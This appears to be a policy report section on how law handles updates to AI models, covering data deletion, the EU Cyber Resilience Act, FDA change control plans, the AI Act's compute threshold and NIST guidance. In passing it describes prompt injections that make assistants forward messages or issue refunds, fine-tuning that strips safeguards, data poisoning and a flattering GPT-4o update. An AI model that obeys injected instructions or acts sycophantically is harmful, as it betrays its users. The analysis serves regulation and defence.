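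Besides meeting the cost, a developer has to find everything about the customer in an enormous mass of unlabelled text before deleting it, and people write the same address in many ways. A model can also infer facts that no single passage states. If one message says that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another says that John lives in Washington, the model can work out where Lucy will be. The participants discussed collecting deletion requests and handling them all at the next scheduled retraining. One doubted that this would work, because as model families mature, developers may update an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

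Gray and Smith also stress that a test has to fit the purpose of the deletion. A developer that wants to stop word-for-word copying should test for that, but a developer that wants to protect somebody's privacy has to check whether the model still outputs the facts in different words.

Hutson and colleagues reach a similar position from a legal perspective: unlearning is a partial remedy, useful alongside collecting less data and limiting what companies do with it. They suggest that providers handle legally significant requests with exact or certified methods, which leave a record for auditors, and use lighter filters for everyday safety. They also warn that an incomplete technical fix can replace real accountability.

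Some lawyers would argue that privacy law has never required perfection. In 2018 the Austrian data protection authority ruled that an insurer had erased a man's data by replacing his details with those of an invented customer. It said the change did not have to be completely irreversible. The EDPB's test of anonymity likewise covers the means that people are reasonably likely to use, not every conceivable attack. If a stranger can't get a customer's address out of a shop's chatbot with any realistic effort, the customer has most of the protection she wanted.

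This argument is persuasive for a hosted model when the person fears disclosure, as long as the shop repeats its tests after each update and nobody releases the weights. The shop could store a hash of the address for its filter instead of the address itself, but "12 Mill Lane" and "12 Mill Ln" have different hashes, so the filter would miss one of them.

Gray and Smith say that suppression can't replace removing training data when it matters what a model learned from. One expert at the roundtable went further and argued that people should care about what a model stores, even if the model doesn't normally reveal it, because users can jailbreak filters.

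Developers can make the duty easier to meet by planning for it before training. The roundtable's participants suggested training a base model on safe material first, then adding the data that people are likely to want deleted. They also discussed saving the weights before each addition, as SISA does. A shop that retrains from a saved copy must also delete the later copies, which the customer's chats still influence.

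## Regulations on updates, versions and vulnerability fixes

Rules on updates apply every time a developer changes a product, whereas an order to delete data from a model usually comes once, after somebody complains. The rules set out which changes need a new check, who must do it, and what the developer must do for users when a flaw appears after release.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies the ordinary duties of a software maker to nearly every connected product, whether or not it contains a trained model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has redesigned its rules for medical devices that use AI so that manufacturers can get future changes approved in advance. The EU's *AI Act* (2024) takes the term "substantial modification" from product law, but for general-purpose models the European Commission has added a test based on how much computation a change required.

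| Rule | When a change needs a new check or brings new duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the security requirements, or changes the product's purpose | Law; reporting duties since September 2026, most others from December 2027 |
| FDA change control plans | It is significant and falls outside the approved plan | In use, under a statute and non-binding guidance |
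| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider didn't plan it, and it affects compliance or changes the purpose | Law; in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties |
| AI Act, general-purpose models modified by another company | It takes more than a third of the original training compute | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026; the threshold is in non-binding guidelines |

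### Software duties applied to weights

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". A model's weights don't fit this definition well, because they are numbers that code reads. The drafters don't seem to have considered whether weights count as software. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that the text mentions artificial intelligence only to refer to the AI Act and never mentions machine learning.

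The gap may matter little, because the Cyber Resilience Act regulates whole products. It defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product" that a cyber threat can exploit. If hidden text in an email makes a phone assistant forward its owner's messages, the product has a flaw, whether it lies in the code or the weights. For high-risk AI products, an introductory passage of the Act also names data poisoning and adversarial attacks as vulnerabilities to consider. But the Act would probably not have required OpenAI to fix the flattering version of GPT-4o, which may have harmed its users, because no attacker was exploiting the fault.

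Manufacturers must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay, including by providing security updates", in relation to the risk. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that doesn't represent the Commission's official position, also accepts a workaround, new configuration advice or switching off the affected feature as a remedy. If the law required a patch for every flaw, nobody could reliably comply for model weights. If the shop offered its chatbot in an app and a prompt injection made the chatbot issue refunds, the shop could probably comply by disabling the refund tool and then adding a permission check, without changing the weights.

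Other duties are harder to apply to a fix that changes a model's weights. Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new functions "where technically feasible", so that users can get a fix without accepting a redesign. Commission staff allow an exception for a PDF reader whose safer file parser rejects some files that used to open. Nearly every fine-tune would need the same exception, because the developer can't confine the change to the insecure answers.

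The manufacturer must also decide whether an update is a substantial modification, which may require a new assessment of the product. A security update that lowers the risk and keeps the product's purpose does not count as one. The Cyber Resilience Act gives "minor adjustments of the source code" as the usual case. A fine-tune adjusts no source code and can change any answer, so the developer can only learn by testing whether it is a substantial modification. For example, a fine-tune might cut the success rate of prompt injections from 5% to 1% but raise the rate at which the chatbot reveals discount codes from 0.1% to 2%. A developer who tested only for prompt injections would miss the increase in revealed codes and record the update as a routine fix.

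Someone who substantially modifies another company's product and supplies it to others takes on the manufacturer's duties. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of guidance the Commission adopted in July, those duties cover only the modified part if the change doesn't affect the security of the whole product. The law firm CMS considers fine-tuning a strong indicator of substantial modification. The legal definition depends on a change's effects, so a fine-tune that only teaches a model some product names might not qualify. But a company whose fine-tune qualifies will struggle to limit its duties to the modified part, since the new weights contribute to every answer.

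Support must normally last at least five years, much longer than many AI models stay current. A manufacturer may stop fixing older versions if users can move to the newest one free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware or software. Suppose a company sells a desktop assistant with 8 billion weights, then releases a successor with 30 billion. At two bytes per weight, the old model takes up 16 gigabytes and the new one 60. Customers with a 24-gigabyte graphics card can't run the new model without buying hardware, so the company would have to keep fixing the old one.

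The testing duty suits models better. According to Orrick's summary, the July guidance requires manufacturers to review whether new threats require new tests, rather than just repeat the same tests at intervals. This is sensible because a model may have learned to resist only older attack prompts.

### Reporting an attack on a model

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" they become aware of. Jones Day (2026) notes that this includes flaws in products already on the market. Manufacturers have 24 hours to give a first warning and 72 hours to provide more detail. The final report is due at most two weeks after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available. A filter counts as a mitigating measure, so the final deadline doesn't depend on repairing the model's weights.

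A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it "in a system without permission of the system owner". This covers an email that hijacks a customer's assistant. It apparently does not cover a person who jailbreaks an open-weight model on their own computer to get help with a weapon, because that person owns the system, even though this is one of the most serious ways to misuse such a model.

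### Hosted and open-weight models

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that people install or otherwise operate themselves. It generally doesn't cover software that they only access remotely, according to Orrick. The Act would therefore usually not cover a chatbot on a website, but it would cover the same company's phone app. It would also cover the app's hosted model if the company developed the model and the app needed it to perform one of its functions.

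If the shop's app uses another company's hosted model, the law probably doesn't cover that model, because the shop did not develop it. The shop still has to secure its own app, and CMS warns that a provider's update can change a product's security assumptions overnight. So the law's update duties apply unevenly to hosted models, which are the easiest for a developer to update. A separate EU directive covers the security of larger cloud providers, but it doesn't cover product updates in the same way.

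How the Cyber Resilience Act treats open-weight models depends largely on what counts as open source. The Act defines free and open-source software as software whose "source code" is openly shared under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Many developers publish weights without the training code or data. Weights could be seen as equivalent to source code, because people modify a model by changing them, or to a compiled program, because people can't read them to learn how the model works. The AI Act avoids this problem by naming "the weights" among the things a developer must publish to qualify for its open-source exemption. The Commission has left the relationship between the two laws for possible later guidance.

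A university that publishes a model for free under an open licence, with no plan to make money from it, would probably have no manufacturer's duties. A company that offers free and paid versions of open-source software has only light duties for the free version. But if the licence on a free model restricts who may use it, the model may not qualify as open source, and the company could have the full duties even though it charges nothing.

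Even a manufacturer with those full duties can't retrieve a dangerous model. Manufacturers must offer fixes, but European Commission staff say manufacturers are not responsible if users decline to install them. Manufacturers may also keep public archives of old versions if they warn users about the risks. Such a warning might deter a shop, but it would attract someone looking for a model with weaker safeguards. The law allows recalls when a manufacturer can't fix a serious flaw, though Commission staff expect recalls to be exceptional. Recalling published weights would require everyone with a copy to cooperate.

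### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally get a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model could do so every time. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, Congress later wrote it into law, and the agency set out its recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA reissued them in August 2025 with the same three parts:

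1. The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
2. The **modification protocol** describes how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance.
3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests and other measures will control the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without returning to the agency, as long as it follows the protocol.

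Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It trained the model on images from two brands of X-ray machine, A and B, and hospitals have begun to buy a third, C. Its plan might say:

- **Modification:** retrain the model once a year with added images from brand C. The purpose and the patient group stay the same.
- **Protocol:** test the new version on 200 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 800 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Release it only if it detects at least 90% of the collapsed lungs overall and 88% for each brand, and correctly clears at least 85% of the other X-rays.
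- **Impact:** the model should miss fewer cases on brand C but might get worse on A or B. The company will therefore report each brand separately, start with three hospitals, and keep the old version ready.

The retrained model correctly clears 704 of the 800 X-rays without a collapsed lung (88%) and detects 184 of the 200 collapsed lungs (92%), so it passes both overall tests. It detects 49 of 50 collapsed lungs on brand A, 39 of 50 on brand B and 96 of 100 on brand C. The 78% detection rate on brand B is a regression that doesn't show in the overall score, and the company can't release the model under the plan.

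The company may retrain and try again, but it should use new test images. If an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five such versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The plan should also require more X-rays from each brand, because a result based on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

If the company released the failed version anyway, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek to seize it or stop its sale. The company would probably need a new authorisation to make the software detect broken ribs as well, since that change isn't in the plan. The agency also recommends telling users that the device has such a plan, what has changed and how well the current version performs. This information is close to the behavioural changelog that would help customers of hosted models.

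A change control plan suits trained weights because it allows for changes that affect more than their target. The regulator approves a procedure and a set of pass marks, and the company can change the weights in any way that meets them. But the plan only prevents regressions that the pass marks cover. Without a separate pass mark for brand B, the company could legally have released the weights with the regression.

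Few manufacturers have used the plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, describes a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan. The study measured uptake, so it can't show whether the plans made devices safer.

There is also little experience with chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, written after March 2026, reports that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. Whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung is a yes-or-no question, but nobody could list everything a general chatbot should continue to do well. The shop could still write a useful plan for its own chatbot, with pass marks for refund answers, resistance to prompt injection and refusals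 of harmless questions.

### The one-third threshold

For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the AI Act takes an approach similar to the FDA's. It defines a substantial modification as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. The Act includes much less detail than the FDA's rules about what a plan for such changes must contain.

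General-purpose models have different rules. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with duties such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of a default value. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification.

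A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed. If a company fine-tunes all the weights, N is the same in both runs, so

C(modification) / C(original) = D(modification) / D(original).

Suppose the shop downloads a model with 8 billion weights that the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The shop would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning it on 6,000 chats of 500 tokens each would process 3 million tokens, and the threshold is about 1.7 million times that amount.

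A fine-tune of this size can change a model's behaviour greatly. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment also used 6,000 examples. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites their work as evidence that anyone with fine-tuning access can do this to an open-weight or hosted model, and argues that existing regulation fails to address it.

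Someone who did this to an open-weight model and published the result would not become its provider under the one-third criterion. The original developer's documents would still describe a model that refuses dangerous requests, although the modified model would not refuse them. But if a company put the modified model into a system for screening job applicants, the effect-based test for high-risk systems would apply, however little the fine-tune cost. If the company sold the model in an app, the Cyber Resilience Act could apply to any security flaws. A general chatbot that gives dangerous advice might fall outside both rules.

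The threshold can also be too broad. A company that trained the model on 6 trillion tokens of Finnish and Estonian text would become a provider even if the model's safety had hardly changed.

Despite these errors, there is a good case for a compute threshold. A small company can estimate its compute before it starts training and know within minutes that it has no new duties. Thousands of people fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and few have the resources to check each model for every possible change. Very large training runs are also more likely to add new abilities, which matter most for the documentation a provider must supply. However, compute is a poor measure of whether a model's safeguards still work. A short set of safety tests, required whenever someone publishes a modified model, would catch cases like Qi's with little effort, though it would miss bad behaviour that appears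 only after certain cues.

### Versions in the Code of Practice

The threshold doesn't apply when a provider updates its own model. The Commission's guidelines treat everything the provider does to the model after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI could therefore release five updates to GPT-4o without legally creating a new model, but its duties would continue throughout.

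The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to update a model's documentation when they release a new version, and to keep the earlier documentation for ten years after the model's release. They don't have to keep the old weights, so an investigator might have a description of a faulty version but no way to test it.

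Developers of the most capable models must also give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider each model's severe risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that a change has seriously weakened that explanation. Further post-training, new tools or more computing per answer can have this effect. If developers make such a change deliberately, they must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the changed model. Even without such a change, they must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

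The requirement to update a model's report covers changes that a version number or hash may not show. For example, the report may need an update if a developer gives the model the ability to make payments, even though the hash of its weights stays the same. The weak point is that the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change matters. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it might have seen no reason for a new assessment.

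### NIST on flaws without a complete fix

In the United States, NIST has mostly extended its software guidance. SP 800-218A (2024) adds items for generative AI to an existing list of secure development practices. It advises developers to protect weights and training data as well as source code, and to check training data for signs of poisoning before using it. It also advises them to decide in advance when to stop using a model or roll it back, and to consider how long retraining would take. The guidance is voluntary, though other frameworks refer to it, including the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

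NIST is more pessimistic in AI 100-2, its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, last revised in March 2025. It warns that most defences lack a proof that they work, that researchers often test them only against known attacks, and that making a model more robust can make it less accurate. When NIST published an earlier edition in 2024, co-author Apostol Vassilev said that some theoretical problems with securing AI remained unsolved, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was "selling snake oil".

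From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", subject to their risk assessment. Language models are well known to be vulnerable to prompt injection, so on a strict reading, an assistant that reads email might never meet this requirement.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". If ordinary code stops an AI assistant from sending messages or money without permission, an injected instruction may achieve very little. A regulator who accepted that this makes the flaw unexploitable would reward manufacturers for putting permission checks outside the model, which is also the defence with the best evidence. Official technical standards could settle the question, but as of July 2026 the EU had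 not formally recognised any for the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

### The case for keeping software rules

Much of an AI product is ordinary code, and many attacks target that code. CMS describes about 100 models on a popular download site that ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them. It adds that when a company uses a commercial model, the vulnerability is typically in how the company connects the model to its product. Existing duties to check components, limit access and report attacks apply directly to these cases, as CISA argued in 2023.

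People also already know how to use the existing rules. Companies have staff who handle vulnerability reports, and regulators can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. Redesigning a rule takes years. The FDA took more than five years to go from its first proposal to final guidance, and about one in twenty new AI devices has used that guidance. In the meantime, a broad duty to handle vulnerabilities can cover attacks that nobody had thought of when legislators wrote it.

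Officials risk accepting the usual evidence of compliance, such as a list of updates and installation rates, for AI models. This is good evidence of whether users of ordinary software are safe, but much weaker evidence for a model. In its school bus recall, Waymo installed a fix on every vehicle and still faced reports of the same dangerous behaviour.

Regulators could ask for better evidence without a new law. The final report on an exploited vulnerability must already include details of the update or other measure the manufacturer used to address it. For a fault in the weights, those details could include how often the attack worked before and after the fix, and any other tests on which the model got worse.
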